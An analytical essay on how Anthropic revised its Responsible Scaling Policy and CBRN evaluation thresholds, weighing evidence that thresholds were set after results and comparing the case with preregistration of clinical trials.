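An AI safety researcher outside Anthropic disputed the change the day after the release. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get this kind of access, and the researcher guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Organised criminal groups, which the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot protect a model from its own employees may not be able to protect it from these groups either. Thieves might also steal the model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and copies could then spread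 to people who want weapons.

Anthropic kept some controls on the excluded group. Any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. These controls make theft by one employee harder, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to show that they can stop an insider with access.

#### Was Anthropic complying before the change?

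More seriously, the researcher charged that Anthropic may have been violating its policy before May 14. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, it is hard to see why the company would lower that standard a week before the release.

The critic granted several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. It might have deleted copies of the weights outside its most secure storage until the new version took effect. A late security assessment might have found a weakness, which Anthropic then covered with stopgaps. Or Anthropic might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after May 14, in which case it broke no rule but left the decision until the last eight days.

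The activation report says that outside audits of Anthropic's first ASL-3 design led to important suggestions for improvement, which makes a late discovery somewhat more plausible. But neither in that report nor in its notes on the revision did the company say whether it had met the old standard or when it concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. Disclosing the relevant dates and whether it had met the old standard would have settled most of the dispute without helping anyone steal the model's weights.

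One respondent told the critic that a careful and unbiased company might do the same thing, because people understand a risk better as it gets closer and sometimes learn that a rule was stricter than necessary. Under a voluntary policy, each company acts on its own best judgement, so outsiders should expect some late changes, whether stricter or looser. The respondent conceded that outsiders can't tell a fair judgement from a biased one, and considered this a good argument for replacing voluntary policies with something firmer. The critic answered that much of a published policy's value comes from letting people comment on it in advance, which a last-minute change prevents.

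The reply is right about companies in general but fits this case poorly. Anthropic's published reason doesn't depend on anything discovered in the spring of 2025. Jailbreaks were already a more likely route to mass misuse than theft in October 2024, when Anthropic last rewrote the standard. The company may have learned while implementing ASL-3 that defending against insiders cost far more than it had expected. That would be a respectable reason to revise the rule, but Anthropic didn't give it.

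The effect on CBRN risk was probably small. The critic did not think temporarily lower security for Opus 4 mattered much, and thought other developers had weaker protections for similarly dangerous models. The episode is better evidence of how far outsiders can verify compliance than of how safe Opus 4 was.

### The promise to define the next level in advance

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before it trained models at the level below. For example, it would define ASL-4, including the tests to detect when a model was approaching it, before training an ASL-3 model. The idea was that a company should decide what counts as too dangerous before it has a model that the decision could affect.

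Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, in March 2025. It had already decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next model, which it released less than two months later. In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic says that thresholds do not naturally come in matching levels and that the old promise therefore added complexity for no benefit. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its public page of updates describes version 2.1 as minor clarifications and mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

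A journalist pointed out the missing promise on the day Anthropic released Opus 4. When others repeated the claim that Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined, an Anthropic employee said this was false. The policy specified the thresholds CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 (for models that could automate a junior researcher's work), and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both.

The journalist and the staff member were partly talking about different things, since a developer can define a threshold without defining the tests for it or the safeguards it requires. Anthropic had published a written definition of the CBRN-4 threshold and had run tests aimed at it, though some, like the creative biology test, had no clear pass mark. It had not published the safeguards, and wrote only that it expected to require ASL-4 and would add details later. The staff member was therefore right that a threshold existed, but Anthropic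 had promised more than that, as the journalist said. The reply's other example was wrong, because AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, despite its number.

Anthropic never published ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN weapons. Eleven months after version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it stopped defining future safety levels.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced almost all of the previous version. The threshold for helping people who have basic training kept most of its wording, but it no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons, and it now applies only to chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

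The higher threshold changed more, and Anthropic changed it again three months later in version 3.3. The table compares the three wordings.

| Version | Who gets the help | How much help | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift | None given in Anthropic's summary |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significant help | Far beyond COVID-19 |
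| 3.3 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Enough to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.0 widened the threshold to include non-state teams, but narrowed it to extreme disasters. Version 3.3 lowered the scale of damage required, which brings more weapons under the threshold. It also changed the criterion from providing significant help to replacing a rare specialist, which makes the threshold harder to reach for a model that mainly speeds up experts.

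This second change mattered almost immediately, because in June Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams. That sounds a lot like significant help under the February wording, so the decision would have depended on whether the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The May wording made it depend instead on whether the model could replace a specialist, and Anthropic concluded that it mostly could not. The old wording might have led to the same conclusion, but Anthropic changed the test a few weeks before making its least certain judgment about whether a model met it.

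The only reason given in the policy's list of changes is that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern". This may well be true, since a threshold that excludes a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 seems badly drawn. But it explains the lower scale of damage better than the new standard of help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a short section on the new threshold, but it came out in August, after the company had already applied the threshold to Mythos 5.

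#### From yes-or-no thresholds to risk reports

By early 2026, Anthropic could neither confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold nor show that they had. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that ruling out its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore begun publishing a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its models, whether or not they crossed that threshold.

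Version 3.0 extended this approach to CBRN weapons. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It also has to acknowledge a significant risk even when competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small. The thresholds still exist, but less depends on exactly when a model crosses one.

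A report suits uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold better than a verdict does, because it can show whether the model is far below the threshold or barely misses it. A verdict of "not crossed" covers both cases. The drawback is that a company can publish a weak argument in its report without breaking a rule, whereas releasing a model above a threshold without the required safeguards would break one. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

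#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, under the original policy this meant pausing development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Version 3.0 has no such general pledge. Anthropic says this is because the risk to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

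The revision clearly loosened the rule, but it does better on the other tests than the May 2025 change. Anthropic announced it openly, argued for it at length, and said it was preparing for a future conflict with the rule and had not yet faced one. The argument is harder to assess. A company may be right that pausing alone would accomplish little, but every developer can say the same by pointing to the others, and a pledge that can be dropped under competitive pressure won't protect people when they most need it.

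Anthropic still paused after dropping its pledge. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive with a section on the company's voluntary actions, also mentions the pause. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas the old pledge would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards first.

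### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower commitments that depend on its rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help people build novel biological weapons does not trigger them unless it also crosses that research threshold.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its protections at least match theirs.

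Neither commitment to delay covers the case where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Uncertainty about competitors also favours going ahead, because both commitments apply only when there is good evidence. In 2025, Anthropic responded to doubt about Opus 4 by strengthening safeguards, but under these clauses it has not promised to delay when in doubt. The current version does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

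*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. It had reworded the threshold twice that year. In July it made the threshold harder to reach by specifying that a constant pace of progress would not count, even if AI was preventing a slowdown. Its decision four months later that it had met the threshold anyway is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic rewords thresholds only to stay below them.

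OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have clauses relevant to CBRN weapons that apply when a rival has released a comparable model with few protections. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards, and Google DeepMind may judge that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, which gives outsiders more to check than Google DeepMind's does. Anthropic has no comparable clause for its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse.

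The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible. Suppose one company blocks 50% of dangerous requests and two others block 95%. An attacker will probably use the first company's model, so the other two could weaken their safeguards a little without adding much risk. But if both drop to 60% and the first company later improves to 95%, they become the weak points. A clause that lets safeguards fall therefore also needs a rule for raising them again. Anthropic has a weak version of such a rule. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

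### Revisions that added requirements

Several revisions made the frameworks stricter. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise about future safety levels, but it also added CBRN-4, a threshold that covers help to state weapons programmes. Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are set below its Critical Capability Levels.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 had only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about the choice of reviewers. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also required Anthropic to share the complete text with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic argued that some information had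 become too sensitive to share with a growing workforce.

Some small revisions have effects that their descriptions leave out. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to publish an extra analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Version 3.3, which Anthropic says "refines" this rule, compares the new model with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Anthropic normally publishes a system card with each model, so the baseline now rises with each release, and a series of small gains may never trigger the extra analysis. The regular Risk Reports partly make up for this because they cover all public models.

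Anthropic's only rule against convenient revisions applies to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its protections. The company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Its policy has no similar rule for capability thresholds, where a convenient revision could matter more. One roadmap goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal method for defeating Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal in October, almost three months early, based on a comparison with outsiders' attacks on its biological classifiers.

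## Whether thresholds were chosen after the fact

In mid-2025, soon after the release of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic wrote that the public information about the company's CBRN tests was "consistent with thresholds being picked to get the outcome Anthropic wanted". He made the remark in passing while criticizing several developers. He thought OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 might each be above their company's threshold, and put the chance that o3 would be above it, if well elicited, at perhaps 35%. He also thought Anthropic had handled its CBRN evaluations better than the other companies.

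The researcher claimed only that the evidence is consistent with biased thresholds, meaning that biased thresholds could have produced it. He was right, but his claim is easy to overstate. Bias is probable only if it is more likely than not, given everything known. Showing bias requires evidence that would be very unlikely if the thresholds had been chosen honestly, such as a dated memo.

### The premises of the charge

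An argument for the stronger claims needs four premises:

- Anthropic gains when it finds that a model is below the threshold.
- It had not published the cut-offs before it had the results.
- It has not published how it derived them.
- Another cut-off that a reasonable person could defend would have changed the verdict.

The table applies them to the uplift trials for three models.

| Premise | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
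|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a finding of "below" | Large | Moderate | Small |
| Cut-offs unpublished before the results | Yes, for 2.8× and 5× | No | No |
| Derivation unpublished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another defensible cut-off changes the verdict | Yes | Arguably | No |

How much Anthropic gained by avoiding a finding against a model depended on how ready its protections were. In February 2025, it reported "significant progress towards ASL-3 readiness", which implies that the protections were unfinished, so a finding against Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have delayed the release. By May the protections were ready, and Anthropic had already decided to use them on its next most advanced model, so a finding against Opus 4 required little more of it. A finding against Sonnet 4 would have put the classifiers, with their computing costs and false alarms, on a second model.

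Anthropic published the 2.8× and 5× figures three months before it reported on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but they apparently first appeared in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, alongside that model's own results. There, Anthropic called its mark of an 80% average score "pre-registered", but it attributed the two ratios to "further threat analysis" and did not call them pre-registered. It also said that scores below 50% would suggest mistakes in several key steps.

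One Anthropic employee scored 91% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's help, but the two groups averaged 50% and 57%, which was well short of 80% but not below 50%. The uplift ratio of about 2.1 was more reassuring because it was under the 2.8× ceiling. The word "further" may only mean that the analysis came after the pre-registration and before the trial. But if Anthropic chose any of these cut-offs after the fact, the 2.8× ceiling in February 2025 is the most likely one.

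A cut-off of 2× would have changed the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it would have been defensible, since Anthropic later used it in a trial with experts. Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, would have passed under either cut-off. To fail it, Anthropic would have needed a cut-off below 1.7× or a rule based on the upper end of the confidence interval, though the result under such a rule is unclear. Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards anyway, so no cut-off would have changed its outcome.

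Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model for which all four premises hold. Even in that case, they show only that the developer had a motive and an opportunity to choose thresholds after the fact. An honest developer would often meet the first three premises too, because every developer gains from releasing its models and few publish their threat analyses.

### What changed from one system card to the next

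If Anthropic was adjusting its tests to get the results it wanted, changes between system cards should tend to make it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold. The table lists changes in the biological tests between February, May and November 2025. The last column is a judgement, and some entries are arguable.

| Test | Earlier | Later | Finding a model "below" became |
|---|---|---|---|
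| Novice uplift trial, rubric | Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1× (February) | The same model at 1.53×, with the ceiling still at 2.8× (May) | Easier |
| Novice uplift trial, upper mark | 80% average score (February) | "Raw uplift" of 0.8, undefined (May) | Unclear |
| LAB-Bench | Retired as a rule-out test (February) | Back with a threshold (May) | Easier |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert level in every subfield (February) | Average expert score (May) | Harder |
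| Long-form virology tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.7% (February) | The same model below Sonnet 4's 55% and 63.5%, with the same cut-offs (May) | Easier |
| Creative biology | Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May) | Compared with the latest models (November) | Easier |
| Expert virology trial | Two days (May) | Four days (November) | Unclear |

The largest change was to the rubric. Deloitte's updated marking scheme cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by about 27%, but Anthropic left the ceiling at 2.8×. If the new scheme lowered every ratio by the same proportion, the equivalent ceiling would be about 2.0×. Opus 4, at 2.53×, would have been above that ceiling and Sonnet 4, at 1.70×, still below it, so the mismatch probably did not change either model's safeguards. But 2.8× no longer represented the same level of performance, even though Anthropic had presented it as the product of threat analysis.

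Something similar seems to have happened with the long-form virology tasks. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% under what Anthropic called its most conservative scoring, which fell between the cut-offs of 50% and 80%. In May, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so the tasks or the scoring must have become harder. Anthropic kept the same cut-offs and did not explain the difference when it reported the scores.

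#### The return of LAB-Bench

In February, Anthropic wrote that it considered LAB-Bench "saturated for the purposes of ASL determination" and no longer a valid rule-out evaluation. In May, it listed the benchmark among its ASL-3 tests, again requiring human-level performance on all four parts. Stein-Perlman pointed this out in a footnote to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* and complained that Anthropic did not mention its earlier statement. He allowed that some such changes might be justified, but the companies don't explain why.

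He is right about the two cards. Anthropic was also still retiring tests in May, when it declared a programming test saturated and "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had probably not met the requirement when Anthropic called the four-part test saturated in February, because Sonnet 4 beat it on three of the four parts and Anthropic still described Sonnet 4 as only "nearing the human baseline". Perhaps the company retired that test too early and then corrected itself, which would have been fine if it had said so.

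Anthropic never specified how much weight it gave LAB-Bench in clearing Sonnet 4. Even without LAB-Bench, three tests with fixed thresholds suggested that ordinary safeguards were enough: the uplift trial, the 33 questions about biological weapons, and the task of designing DNA that evades screening. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for the first two absurd.

#### The near miss of November 2025

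Anthropic pre-registered two thresholds for a Claude Opus 4.5 trial in which people with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. An uplift ratio above 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be "an important signal" of growing capability. The results were 1.97× and 5.8 failures. The assisted group's average score was 0.668, and about one more percentage point would have raised the ratio to 2×.

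A manipulated evaluation would likely produce a result just under the threshold, but honest trials also produce close results. Extending the trial from two days to four gave both groups more time, so it could have helped or hurt the model. Anthropic called the thresholds "highly conservative" and warned that it might update them.

Mythos Preview may have met the other mark, 4.5 critical failures, in 2026. According to *Section 2* of hugobowne's unofficial summary of the model's card, people using it averaged 4.3 critical failures, which is low enough to meet the mark if the trials were comparable. Anthropic did not find that the model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, and by then it had also replaced the threshold that the mark was meant for. The trials are also noisy, since people using the newer Opus 4.6 had more critical failures (6.6) than people using Opus 4.5.

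### The accusation of 2024

In an earlier case, a critic mistakenly accused Anthropic of downgrading a binding threshold without amending its policy. The first version of the policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to keep itself running and acquire resources without human help. The critic understood the policy to mean that a 50% success rate on certain tasks would put a model at ASL-3. In a report on its 2024 evaluations, Anthropic described 50% on a set of five tasks as a "yellow line", which sounded like only a warning.

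An Anthropic employee answered that "yellow line" was just the company's name for a threshold translated into test scores. Another outside researcher compared the documents and mostly agreed with the employee. The policy had listed the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change, and the threshold covered a broader class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, the critic withdrew the accusation, writing that the policy was ambiguous but had not really made the commitment he had read into it.

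The researcher who examined the documents still thought the test was poor. A warning line should be easier to reach than the threshold it protects, but this one used the same 50% on a tiny sample. If a model could do exactly half of all such tasks, it would pass two or fewer of five randomly chosen ones half the time, and look safe. (Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, which made the test more sensitive.)

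So two published statements can appear to conflict because an outsider misread one of them, and the table could include such a case. But the critic misread the policy because Anthropic wrote it ambiguously, and ambiguity usually helps the company that gets to interpret the text.

### Evidence against the charge

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 even though its ratio in the trial was under the 2.8× ceiling. This is good evidence against a crude version of the charge that the threshold was chosen after the fact. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model, so the trial result had little influence on that model's safeguards either way.

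A fair test of whether Anthropic set its thresholds to get the outcome it wanted has to specify that outcome first. The obvious candidate is ordinary safeguards for as many models as possible, and Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4 counts against that. Anthropic may instead have wanted to protect Opus 4 and clear the cheaper Sonnet 4, but if every possible verdict counts as the one the company wanted, no evidence could count against the charge.

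When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also warned publicly of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, which made it more embarrassing to find otherwise. Stein-Perlman observed in August 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Three months earlier, companies had said that their models did not. This change suggests that the companies were not setting thresholds that no model could reach, although they may have found it easier to admit danger once they had safeguards ready.

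Anthropic shares its full CBRN assessments, including thresholds and results it keeps from the public, with its outside red-teamers and the partners who test models before release. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises the capability report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. This scrutiny makes crude manipulation riskier but doesn't rule it out, because the internal critics are employees and the partners have not published a view on how Anthropic set its thresholds.

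Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive. This is a good reason to hide the contents of a test and parts of a threat analysis, but it doesn't explain why the company leaves out the date on which it chose a cut-off, since that date would be useless to a weapon-maker. On the other hand, Anthropic volunteered many of the facts that critics use against it, including the drop from 2.1× to 1.53×, which someone rigging the numbers would probably have left out.

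### How bias can arise without bad faith

Nobody has to intend a result for a preference to influence it. Setting up a trial involves many choices with more than one respectable answer, and people who hope for a particular verdict will tend to find the arguments for one answer slightly more convincing. Suppose that a model's ratio would be 3.2× under neutral choices, and that each of two choices can lower it by 10%. If both go the company's way, the ratio is

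3.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 2.6

The model is now under the 2.8× ceiling, and the team could defend each choice. The rubric change in Anthropic's trial had a bigger effect than these two choices combined.

The RNA test for novel weapons involves a choice of this kind, between giving humans and the model similar amounts of time and giving them similar amounts of money. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units in which models read and write text), worth about $50. It puts a specialist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour and estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. Matching the money would let the model do much more work. Since either comparison seems fair, a developer that hopes for a low score could choose to match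 time without intending to bias the result.

Deadlines make this worse because they affect when people stop checking. In February 2025, the first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were complicated, so the testers and the stress-testing team went through several rounds of feedback before the final report. They may just have been thorough, but if a team with a release date keeps discussing a worrying result and stops once it is acceptable, its errors will mostly understate the risk. In May, Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without waiting for the further work it planned on the uplift trial. It might have kept checking for longer if the early result had been bad.

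### Why honest uncertainty looks much the same

Honest people doing a new and difficult job could also have produced almost all of this history. A marking scheme written before any trial will need correcting afterwards, and testers learn that a benchmark is easier or harder than they thought. Anyone as unsure as Anthropic was about how test scores translate into real-world uplift would have trouble justifying a threshold of 2.8 over 2 or 3.5, and would probably revise the tests often.

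When tests show as little about the risk as Ho and Berg found, even someone unbiased has to use judgement to reach a verdict.

Critics of Anthropic's process have often agreed with its verdicts. An outside researcher who found the published evidence on Opus 4.5 "pretty weak" still thought the model was very likely below the higher CBRN threshold, partly because earlier models had been below it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release that model with ASL-3 safeguards but that its process was "breaking down" and might not reliably get the next decision right. A company can choose a cut-off after the fact and still reach the correct verdict, so agreement with the verdict doesn't show how the company chose the cut-off.

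### How far the evidence should move a reader

To get from "consistent with" to "probable", one has to compare how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose that a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's preferences influenced its thresholds, and that the published history is twice as likely if they did. The probability then becomes

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.46

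The evidence raises the probability of bias from 30% to 46%, which still leaves it slightly less likely than not. A reader who started at 10% would end at 18%, and one who started at 50% would end at 67%.

"Twice as likely" is an assumption, but the changes to the tests suggest it is about right. Five changes have a fairly clear direction, and four of those made it easier to find a model below the threshold. If honest changes were equally likely to go either way, exactly four of five would favour the company about 16% of the time. If bias gave each change a 75% chance of favouring the company, the figure would be about 40%, or 2.5 times as high. But the changes are not independent, since several came from the same overhaul of the tests, and another reader might classify one or two differently. Either problem would justify a smaller factor.

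Evidence against bias should be weighed in the same way. If Anthropic's caution with Opus 4 and its early warning about ASL-3 are together half as likely with bias as without it, they cancel the factor of two and the probability of bias returns to 30%. Reasonable people can choose other numbers and end up above 50%. Getting close to proof is much harder. A reader who starts at 30% would need evidence about 44 times as likely with bias as without it to reach 95%, and a handful of unexplained changes cannot provide that.

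### Documents that would settle the matter

The most useful document would be the threat analysis behind the 2.8× and 5× cut-offs, along with the date its authors first saw results from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial. If they fixed the numbers before seeing any results, the main suspicion about those cut-offs is wrong. If someone raised the ceiling from an earlier draft after seeing 2.1×, the charge is close to proven, unless there was an independent reason for the change. The analysis might also give a range of acceptable ceilings. The choice of 2.8× would be unimportant if that range were 2.7× to 2.9×, but with a range of 1.5× to 5×, the authors could have justified almost any verdict.

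Anthropic's pre-registration would show whether the 80% mark was originally the only criterion and what the company had planned to do with an average between 50% and 80%. Deloitte's two marking schemes, with the reasons for the revision, would show whether Deloitte knew how the new scheme would affect the ratio. Deloitte could also mark the Claude 4 plans under the old scheme, which would replace the estimated 2.0× equivalent ceiling with a measured one.

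Outside partners already have the complete assessments, but these may not show when each cut-off was chosen. Dated drafts of the capability reports would show that, and how the verdicts developed over the rounds of feedback. The stress-testing team's critiques would show whether anyone inside objected to the cut-offs or to the return of LAB-Bench.

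## Criteria fixed in advance

Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument about its 2.8× ceiling by publishing the ceiling, and the consequences of scoring above or below it, in a dated document before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial. That would have been a pre-committed criterion, which is a decision rule that people record, along with the action it triggers, before they know the results. Medical researchers have registered rules for their trials for about two decades, and Amazon published a detailed rule for CBRN uplift in 2026, so there is some evidence about how well the method works.

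### The parts of a criterion

A complete criterion has eight parts. The table shows what a developer would record for each one and which option it would give up.

| Part | What the developer records | What it can no longer do once it has the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The task, participants, marking scheme and elicitation | Drop a test that the model passes, or mark it more strictly |
| Baseline | The people or tools that the model has to beat | Switch to a stronger control group |
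| Statistic | An average, a ratio or the best of several attempts, and the allowance for chance | Report whichever figure looks safest |
| Cut-off | A number and the reasoning behind it | Move the line to the other side of the score |
| Middle scores | What happens while the result is unclear | Treat "unclear" as "below" |
| Action | The safeguards or delay that follow | Accept the result and release the model anyway |
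| Date | A time-stamped copy that outsiders can check | Present a new line as an old one |
| Amendments | Who may change the rule, when, and what they must disclose | Quietly rewrite any of the other parts |

A criterion with missing parts can be read in many ways. If a team has two respectable options for each of the first five parts, it can read the same trial in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and fixing only the cut-off still leaves 16. Anthropic's pre-registered marks for Opus 4.5 were incomplete in this sense, because a result past them counted only as a signal.

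A fuller rule for the novice uplift trial could count a model as below the threshold only if the upper end of the 95% interval around its uplift ratio is under 2.8. If the interval includes 2.8, the model would get the ASL-3 safeguards until a larger trial produces a clear result. Opus 4 would have received the safeguards automatically under this rule. Sonnet 4's upper bound was roughly 2.5 or 3.0, depending on what Anthropic's ± figures mean, so the people writing the rule would have had to define those figures first.

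A rule counts as pre-committed only if it was written before the first test of any version of the new model. Anthropic tested several versions of the Claude 4 models during training, so even if it had recorded a cut-off the day before the final test, staff could already have seen the scores of a nearly identical model. The rule should also list the scores of earlier models that its writers already knew, because those scores make the next result easier to guess.

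### What registration did for drug trials

A drug trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If a drug does nothing and researchers check ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one of them looks like a success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

In a drug trial, researchers can avoid picking whichever outcome favors the drug by naming one primary outcome in advance and judging the drug by that. They record it in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry that opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors made registration before the trial a condition of publication in their journals.

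Evidence that fixing criteria in advance matters comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

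In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they could have chosen their outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%. This is better evidence than the drop in the success rate, because it shows what choosing an outcome could have done within the same set of trials.

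Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop. All the trials in the later group were registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused it. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running trials.

A change in what the trials measured does not explain the drop. Many early trials measured a stand-in for health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, on which a benefit may be easier to show. But by a rough count from their list of trials, those that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events still went from 7 successes in 14 to 1 in 21. The dates are a bigger problem for the registration theory, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened. Their researchers had probably chosen a primary outcome before they could register it there,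 so registration can't have made them choose carefully at the start, though it could have stopped them from switching at the end.

Two successes in 25 is also low for big trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* analysed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably reduced the number of false successes, but by less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

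The lesson from drug trials needs adjusting for AI, because a drug company hopes to find an effect, while an AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none. Naming the decisive test in advance stops a developer from emphasising whichever tests the model fails, but the developer can still run a trial that is too small or too poorly run to find anything. The criterion therefore also needs a margin like the ones drug regulators use.

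### Outcomes switched despite registration

Researchers often depart from the plans they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 89 articles that had checked thousands of studies, mostly in medicine, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a primary outcome that differed from the registered plan. Many of the articles did not report whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these cases may be harmless. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that the primary outcome had changed in 104 of 212 reports, and only 16 of those 104 justified the change.

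Switching a trial's primary outcome seems to make the treatment look better, though it's uncertain by how much. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 registered trials. Where they could calculate a treatment effect, it was 16% larger on average in the trials with a change. When they left out trials with more than two groups, the difference shrank to about 4%, which could easily be chance.

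Medical journals were supposed to catch these changes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks and found discrepancies in 58. They counted a change as correct reporting if the researchers had declared it. Most of the problems involved secondary or additional outcomes, and researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected every one.

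Giving reviewers the registration may not be enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial in which journals did this, with no detectable effect on discrepancies between the registration and the finished paper. *Discrepancy review* tested whether it was practical to assign one reviewer to compare the two. An AI developer publishes its own system card without a journal or a referee, so unless somebody takes on that job, a recorded criterion could be about as easy to ignore as an unrecorded one.

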